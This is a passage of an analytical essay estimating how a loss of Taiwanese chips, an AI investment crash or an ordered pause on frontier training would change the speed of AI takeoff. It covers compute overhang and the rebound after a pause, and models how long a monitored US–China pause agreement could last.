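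Automation makes the loss worse because the researchers also run on chips. A lab with a fifth of the compute can run a fifth as many experiments and a fifth as many AI researchers. Each researcher is as fast and able as before, and a smaller team duplicates less work, so the estimate uses an exponent of only 0.25 for team size. Combined with the exponent of 0.5 for experiments, this gives a total slowdown of 5^(0.5 + 0.25), or 3.3, rounded up in the estimate to 3.5 because experiments may matter even more by then. For a tenfold cut, the same exponents give 5.6, close to the more elaborate model's result. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both estimates rest on people's judgments about how much compute matters to research, and no lab has tested them by cutting its compute this much.

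### Before automated research and during it

A cut-off during automated research would slow progress by a larger factor for each chip lost, but there would be much less progress left to delay. Runs of the AI Futures Model with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings show how strongly the date matters. These runs stop the growth of compute without destroying any:

| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
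|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

If compute growth stops three years before the expected date of automated coding, automated coding is delayed by about nine years. If growth stops little more than a year before that date, the delay is only about one year, because the lab already has most of the chips it needs. The takeoff that follows still lasts three times as long as it would if growth had continued.

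The calendar dates are outdated. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, losing Taiwan's chips in early 2027 would resemble the middle row more than the bottom one. If automation is instead a decade away, losing the chips now could be among the largest influences on when AGI arrives.

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, which models military attacks on AI infrastructure, found the same pattern. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's AI chips had surprisingly little effect because growing deliveries soon replaced them. Destroying the chip factories caused a peak delay almost ten times as long, but that advantage faded as AI advanced. By the time anyone had clear evidence of very powerful systems, the chips needed to reach superintelligence were mostly in place. No combination of strikes in the last year before superintelligence delayed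 it by more than three years.

A blockade would do even less in a short takeoff. If chip deliveries stopped on the first day of an eight-month takeoff, then at the growth and loss rates used earlier, a lab would have about 55 percent of the chips it would otherwise have had after eight months. Using the forum estimate's exponents, research would by then be about 1.6 times slower, with smaller slowdowns in the earlier months. The takeoff might last a couple of months longer. The missing chips would matter far more in a takeoff that would otherwise last eight years.

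### Who gains from a shortage

Companies that already own chips would gain on their rivals. Cloud companies could raise rents, and a start-up that had planned to buy its first large cluster in 2027 might find none for sale. Labs that rent most of their compute could lose access to it, even with good contracts, if the owners decided to use the chips themselves.

A government could give one lab an even larger advantage. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* considers a case where a country under attack gives 90 percent of its surviving compute to its leading lab, which stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the lab can end up further ahead than it would have been without the attack.

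Suppose the leading lab has 10 percent of its country's chips and uses 37 percent of those to serve customers, the share used in the model. That leaves 6.3 percent of the national stock for research. If the government gives the lab 90 percent of the stock for research, its research compute immediately rises about 14-fold. Even if the stock then shrank 10 percent a year, the lab would have more research compute for almost three years than it would have had with uninterrupted 2.2-fold annual growth. A blockade meant to slow American AI could therefore speed it up during the years when a takeoff seems most likely. In practice, chips spread across many companies' data centres are less useful than one large cluster, and a government that seized them would cut off every business that relied on them.

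Whether China gained on the United States would depend on China's own chip production. China has about 14 percent of the world's AI compute, and much of that relies on chips from the same Taiwanese factories, which China imports legally, smuggles in or rents on servers abroad. The United States would lose more new chips but start with a far larger stock, and after an invasion it would almost certainly stop selling chips to China.

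The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei on an older process. In early 2025 Thompson thought SMIC would struggle to advance without extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But China is preparing to manage without Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning the country's companies from having their advanced chips made in foreign factories, including TSMC's.

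A made-up example shows how long an advantage in existing chips could last. The United States starts with 70 units of compute and China with 14. Each country loses 10 percent of its compute a year, and each country's domestic factories add 3 units in the first year. American output then stays flat while Chinese output grows by half each year. The American lead shrinks from 5:1 to about 3.4:1 after two years and 2.5:1 after three, and China overtakes in the sixth year. A cut-off would therefore leave the United States ahead through a short takeoff, but it could lose its lead in a long one.

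The 2025 invasion simulation is more pessimistic for the United States. In one version, an invasion in November 2026 and the theft of an American model leave the leading American lab only eight months ahead. But the simulation assumes that the Chinese lab's compute keeps growing fivefold each year after the invasion, which is hard to believe because China also depends on Taiwanese chips.

China could also gain through bargaining. If it blockaded Taiwan or seized some outlying islands, the United States might relax export controls or give China access to TSMC as part of a settlement. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes this as a major risk, particularly if American leaders did not yet think AI was decisive and so saw the chips as an ordinary trade concession.

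### Whether an American lead invites an attack

Thompson argues in Stratechery that American success in AI could endanger the chip supply. China has had good reasons to wait before moving against Taiwan, because its military position improves each year and it needs TSMC's chips. If the United States came close to AI that gave it an unbeatable military advantage, waiting would become dangerous for China. If export controls had already cut China off from TSMC, it would lose little by destroying the factories, which it could do with missiles instead of an invasion. Thompson therefore recommends selling China advanced chips and letting its companies use TSMC, while banning sales of the machines it would need to make such chips itself.

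This advice would also give China more compute for its own AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The disagreement is partly about whether it is more dangerous for China to have better AI or to have less to lose if Taiwan's chip supply is cut off.

Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that the wider supply chain protects Taiwan better than TSMC alone does. An invader who captured the factories intact could not run them without Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software. China therefore could not gain a chip industry by conquest the way a country can gain an oil field. This is a strong argument against invading to take the factories, but a much weaker one if China only wants to deny them to the United States, as in Thompson's scenario.

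A denial attack would still do severe harm to China, which would lose its own supply of imported chips and might face US retaliation against its factories. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares such a crisis with the closure of Hormuz, which alone led the International Monetary Fund to warn of a possible global recession.

An American lead might also be less decisive than Thompson's argument requires. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney points out that even superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before its owner noticed. Military computers can be cut off from outside networks, and an imperfect attack could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. If China were confident in its nuclear deterrent, it would have less reason to strike first. To strike, it would have to believe that its deterrent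 was about to fail, that the United States would exploit this, and that striking was worth the risk of a world war.

The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that AI has changed Beijing's aims much. Chinese leaders wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed, and Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to unification. On this view, AI mainly raises the stakes for Washington. Whatever Beijing or Washington thought about superintelligence, a war could start over Taiwanese politics and cut off the chips as a side effect.

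Timing further weakens the case for an attack. China's leaders would probably want clear evidence of an overwhelming American lead before risking war, but by then the United States might already have all the chips it needed. This problem is worst in a fast takeoff. In a slow one, China could watch the lead grow for years while new chips still mattered, so the incentive to attack the chip supply would be stronger and last longer.

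## What a funding collapse or an ordered pause would do

If the supply of chips from Taiwan were lost, researchers could still work with the chips they had. In a financial crash, factories could still make chips, but AI companies could no longer afford to order as many or do as much research. A government order to stop training more capable models might not affect chip production or other research. These interruptions would also end differently, and after some of them AI could improve faster than it did before.

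| | Chip cut-off | Funding collapse | Pause on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow of new chips | Nearly stops | Shrinks as buyers cancel orders | May continue |
| Stock of chips | Slowly shrinks; chips become expensive | Grows slowly; chips become cheap | May keep growing |
| Algorithmic progress | Continues, but experiments cannot grow | Slows as labs cut research | Continues unless the order covers it |
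| After it ends | Factories take years to rebuild | Surviving labs rent cheap chips, then wait for new data centres | Labs can soon train much larger models |

### If investors stop paying

Investors could lose confidence in AI companies even while AI kept improving, so a crash would be weak evidence that AI had stalled. *AI stocks could crash* suggests that a single year in which AI revenue failed to double might be enough to start a sell-off. A recession or higher interest rates could also start one. *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* lists trouble at TSMC and disappointment with one over-hyped product as other possible causes.

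The largest cloud companies would be vulnerable because together they already spend more than their businesses bring in. Some also own shares in AI labs and count increases in the shares' value as profit. If a lab had to sell new shares at a lower price, the cloud companies holding its shares would report losses just when they needed to borrow.

Even a severe crash would probably not stop the stock of chips from growing. Suppose spending on chips halves in 2027 and then stays flat, while each dollar buys 49 percent more computing power every year, as it does now. The world's stock would grow from about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 78 million a year later and 115 million by the end of 2028. The 2028 stock would be more than twice the starting stock, but only a third of what it would be if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year. By contrast, two years without Taiwan's chips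 would shrink the stock by about a fifth.

In this example the stock grows about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. If the growth of AI's time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes, progress would slow to about 40 percent of its earlier pace.

Individual labs could do much better or worse. Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year on compute, with $12 billion coming from customers and $8 billion from investors. If the investors leave, the lab has to cut its spending by 40 percent. But if compute rents also fall by half, the remaining $12 billion buys 20 percent more compute than before. A lab with long contracts at the old prices wouldn't benefit from the lower rents. Second Thoughts describes OpenAI's early data centre deals as an advantage while chips are scarce, but they could become a burden in a slump.

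### What happened to telecoms

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay far more optical fibre than anyone yet needed. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million. The cables still worked, and internet traffic kept growing.

Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) makes this comparison and calls the AI boom a productive bubble. It predicts that the data centres will outlast the companies paying for them, as railways and unused "dark" fibre did. It also separates whether AI works from whether today's investments pay off, because profits depend on how fast organisations adopt AI.

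Fibre can sit unused for a decade and still be useful, but AI chips last several years and newer ones soon do the same work more cheaply, so a glut of chips quickly loses its value. AI investment also pays directly for the experiments that improve AI, so a crash would probably slow AI more than the telecoms crash slowed the internet.

Recovery would come in two stages. Labs with money could rent cheap chips almost at once, since other companies use most of the world's AI chips. Adding new chips would take much longer, because factories take years to expand and cautious investors would probably want to see profits first.

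A slump could also narrow the American lead over China. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long term. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Private investment built much of that advantage, which would shrink if American companies stopped buying chips while the Chinese government kept paying for China's.

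### What a pause would stop

"Pause" can mean several things. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a lab that stops all frontier training runs, and perhaps small-scale capabilities research, and moves staff to safety and products. The lab would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. *We're not ready* proposes a much broader halt that also covers the hardware most useful for large training runs and new algorithms that would contribute to them.

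Anthropic recently delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Krym, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that such a delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks its model gives a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the model eventually trained is better.

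A waiting period before a lab may use its newest model for research would probably delay takeoff more than postponing one training run, because it slows the feedback from better models to better research. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait applied throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty.

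### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is the gap between the largest training run that a lab could start soon and the largest it has done. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it in factors of ten. If a lab's largest run used 10²⁷ operations and it could now manage one with 10²⁹, its overhang is two factors of ten. The extra chips can include ones that the lab now uses for customers or experiments, but not ones that nobody has made yet.

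A pause could lead to a jump in AI capabilities when it ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* gives the example of a worldwide ban on AI progress that is fully lifted after five years. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers can suddenly train with far more compute than they could before it. Within a year, people might encounter systems as good as those they would otherwise have reached through five years of small improvements.

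The size of the jump depends on what limits progress. A two-year pause would lead to a burst of catch-up growth if labs could return to where they would have been without it, but would only delay progress by two years if they had to resume at their old pace. *Cruxes for overhang* predicts an outcome between these two, partly because labs learn from each training run. For example, a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the lab had already done one of 10²⁷.

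A lab that pauses alone risks less if labs can catch up quickly, because it can recover much of its lead when it restarts. Otherwise, it loses about as much time as it spent paused.

AI Impacts looked for large jumps after a pause in other technologies and found no clear example. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes two partial cases, land speed records and the US navy between the world wars, but the jump in land speed did not last and no other great power's navy showed the same pattern. A reader of AI Impacts replied that AI may be different, because most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper. The historical record is therefore only weak evidence against a large jump.

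A limit on compute could also push researchers to find more efficient methods. If some of those methods worked at large scale too, labs would have more chips and better ways to use them when the limit ended. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* suggested this, but its author was sceptical because labs already have every reason to look for efficient methods. Josephson found that the most valuable past advances worked best at large scale. This supports the author's doubt, since researchers limited to small runs might not recognise such advances.

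### Altman's argument for starting early

In a February 2023 essay, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman cited compute overhang as a reason to build AGI sooner. He suggested that if AGI came early, less unused compute would have built up, so takeoff would be slower and society would have more time to adapt while AI improved gradually.

A year later, according to press reports, Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. Critics said this undercut his case, because if a small supply of chips makes takeoff slower, building many more should make it faster.

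Altman's defenders replied that labs put new AI chips to work at once, which gives people experience with each generation of systems. Chips would be more dangerous if they piled up for 20 years before anyone learned to build AGI on them. This distinction is fair but answers only part of the objection, because once AI can do research, a lab can move chips from customers to research, so chips already in use can still speed up a takeoff. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world's stock of AI chips grew about 36-fold in the three years after Altman's essay.

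His argument is strongest if the chip supply would grow at the same rate whatever labs did. It is weaker if trying to build AGI early leads companies to make more chips, as the success of ChatGPT did.

### A two-year pause in numbers

To see how much progress a pause could store up, suppose that in a normal year the compute available for the largest training run doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year from 2025 to 2027, a little faster than the doubling assumed here.

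Suppose governments stop frontier training for two years just as AI reaches human level, and algorithmic progress continues at half its usual exponential rate. Algorithms would then become three times as efficient over the two years instead of nine times.

If compute keeps doubling, a lab can use 4 × 3 = 12 times as much effective compute when the pause ends. That equals log₆ 12 ≈ 1.39 years of ordinary progress, or about 17 months. If compute stays frozen, the lab has only the threefold gain from algorithms, which equals about seven months of ordinary progress.

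The table shows how long takeoff lasts after the pause if the lab can use the stored gain immediately and growth then returns to sixfold a year:

| Extra effective compute that superintelligence needs | No pause | After a pause, compute doubling yearly | After a pause, compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 23 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 1,000-fold | 46 months | 30 months | 39 months |

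If superintelligence needs 30 times as much effective compute, growing compute shortens takeoff from nearly two years to six months. The two-year pause then delays superintelligence by only about seven months, because the lab makes up the other 17 months. With compute frozen, the delay is about 17 months. If superintelligence needs 1,000 times as much effective compute, takeoff still lasts years in every column.

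The example overstates the speed of the rebound because training a model takes months. But if labs could keep finding better algorithms at their full pace during the pause, the rebound would be faster than in the example. If governments froze compute and also stopped all work on algorithms, no improvements would build up during the pause, and the full two years would be added to the wait.

### How long an agreement could last

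Growing compute could also make a pause harder to keep. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between a leading country and a rival that is six months behind. Gan reuses the 18-month takeoff from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which runs from an Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 according to

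d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Here *K* is the country's installed compute, *x* is the share it uses for capability research, and φ(*F*) measures how much the AI itself helps. With the same compute, research at the end of takeoff goes ten times as fast as at the start. Compute doubles every six months, even during a pause.

The rival advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Each month, copying closes about 10.6 percent of the gap between them. Copying accounts for 81 percent of the rival's initial progress but slows as the gap narrows, so if the leader stops, the rival takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

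If both countries pause, the gap stays the same but their chips keep accumulating. A rival that secretly restarts later in the pause can do research faster, so the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond:

| Months into the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
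| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

On Gan's scale, an open race is worth 1.0 to each country, a pause without monitoring costs is worth 2.5, and cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2. A country that is caught in time gets the race, worth 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent, so inspectors don't need to catch every violation. But as the available time shrinks, they have to search more intensively to keep the same chance, which raises monitoring costs. After 18.9 months, those costs use up everything the countries gain by cooperating.

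Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit on the pause's length to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also verifiably do the same safety research, the pause becomes more valuable and can last 25.5 months. Faster compute growth lowers the limit, to 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months.

These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the countries' payoffs rather than measuring them. Gan also assumes compute grows fourfold a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth of the world's stock. If compute did not grow, a secret project would take as long to catch up late in the pause as at the start.

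The agreement may also be less durable than it looks because Gan's main case assumes that the rival's own research capacity is only 13 percent of the leader's. Parrack estimates that China has a ninth of America's compute, which would give it about 33 percent under the model's square-root rule. Gan's nearest cases, at 27 and 42 percent, reach their limits after only 8 and 2.5 months. The comparison is rough because Parrack counts all of each country's AI chips, and in these cases Gan also assumes that the rival copies less.

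Gan also puts the model's own estimates of catastrophe risk into the game. Racing at the start carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, so a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than race. Its threat to restart would be believable only once safety research had made racing less dangerous. With these estimates, an agreement works only between about month 6 and month 10.

All of these limits are far shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Under Plan A, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Gan's result shows that these terms matter because they could make monitoring cheaper or slow the growth of secret computing capacity.

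### Making the jump smaller

A pause that also limited chip production would leave less compute for catching up afterward. Even without such a limit, a pause might reduce chip production, because companies would have less reason to buy chips for training. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects a pause to frighten investors and lead to an "AI winter", with only the gradual improvement of chips left to drive progress. That would be closer to a funding collapse than to a rebound. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk that people who stopped AI development would take an extremely long time to restart it. Both could be partly right, since investors might stay away for years but eventually return.

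Customer demand makes a complete collapse in chip orders less likely. The think tank IFP proposes that if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, companies should move compute and staff to serving users or building applications. This would let people keep benefiting from AI and reduce the cost of a pause, but it would also sustain spending on chips that a lab could later move back to research.

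Governments could end a pause gradually instead. In the example with compute doubling every year, labs have four times as much compute after two years as they used in their last frontier run. Suppose regulators then let the largest permitted run grow fourfold a year. The limit would take another two years to catch up with the available compute, which would still be doubling every year. *We're not ready* suggests a similar approach, with small increases followed by further pauses. But a cap on training compute would not slow the release of better algorithms.

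Paul Christiano argues that labs should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In the two-year example, stopping algorithmic progress while compute kept doubling would cut the stored gain from 17 months to nine. It would also leave fewer new methods for a spy to steal.

The extra time a pause gives for safety work may outweigh the danger of a jump in progress afterwards. In Gan's model, a programme that starts at full speed after a 24-month pause completes takeoff in 6.5 months instead of 18. But the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent, compared with 80 percent in a race, because both countries do safety research during the pause. With a 12-month pause, the chance is 27 percent.

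This result depends heavily on assuming that safety research done on weaker AI keeps protecting people from stronger AI, and that the first country to finish takeoff also ends the danger from its rival. If the rival can still cause a catastrophe afterwards, a 24-month pause helps much less, lowering the risk from 99 percent in a race to 79 percent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable but wants to slow it down. A lab that keeps training increasingly capable models during a slowdown uses part of its growing compute, which leaves a smaller overhang than a full stop would. Safety researchers also get newer systems to study, but less time before each advance.

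### When an interruption would make takeoff fast

An interruption would turn a slow takeoff into a fast one only if a large reserve built up, labs could use it within months, and the reserve covered most of the remaining distance to superintelligence. The interruption would also have to end suddenly, or someone would have to evade it.

A chip cut-off is unlikely to leave a large reserve of unused compute, because the stock of chips shrinks and new factories take years to build. It would leave some unused algorithmic gains only if labs had too few chips to train new models with them. A funding collapse could create a larger reserve for one company. If a lab raised its share of the world's chips from 10 to 40 percent by renting them cheaply, it would have four times as much compute, worth about nine months of progress at the rates in the example. But it would need a lot of money at a time when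 investors had little confidence in AI.

A pause limited to frontier training is the most likely kind to cause a fast takeoff, especially if it begins when AI is close to automating research. When the pause ended, a lab could restart with many more AI researchers and more chips for their experiments. A much earlier pause could produce a large jump in ability but still leave AI far from superintelligence.

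The danger also depends on whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed amount of compute. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of this within about three years at over 50 percent, while Ege Erdil still considers it unlikely. If Kokotajlo is right, takeoff could be fast even without an interruption, and extra chips would make it faster. If Erdil is right, progress after a pause would depend more on chips, so a freeze on compute would do more to prevent a jump.
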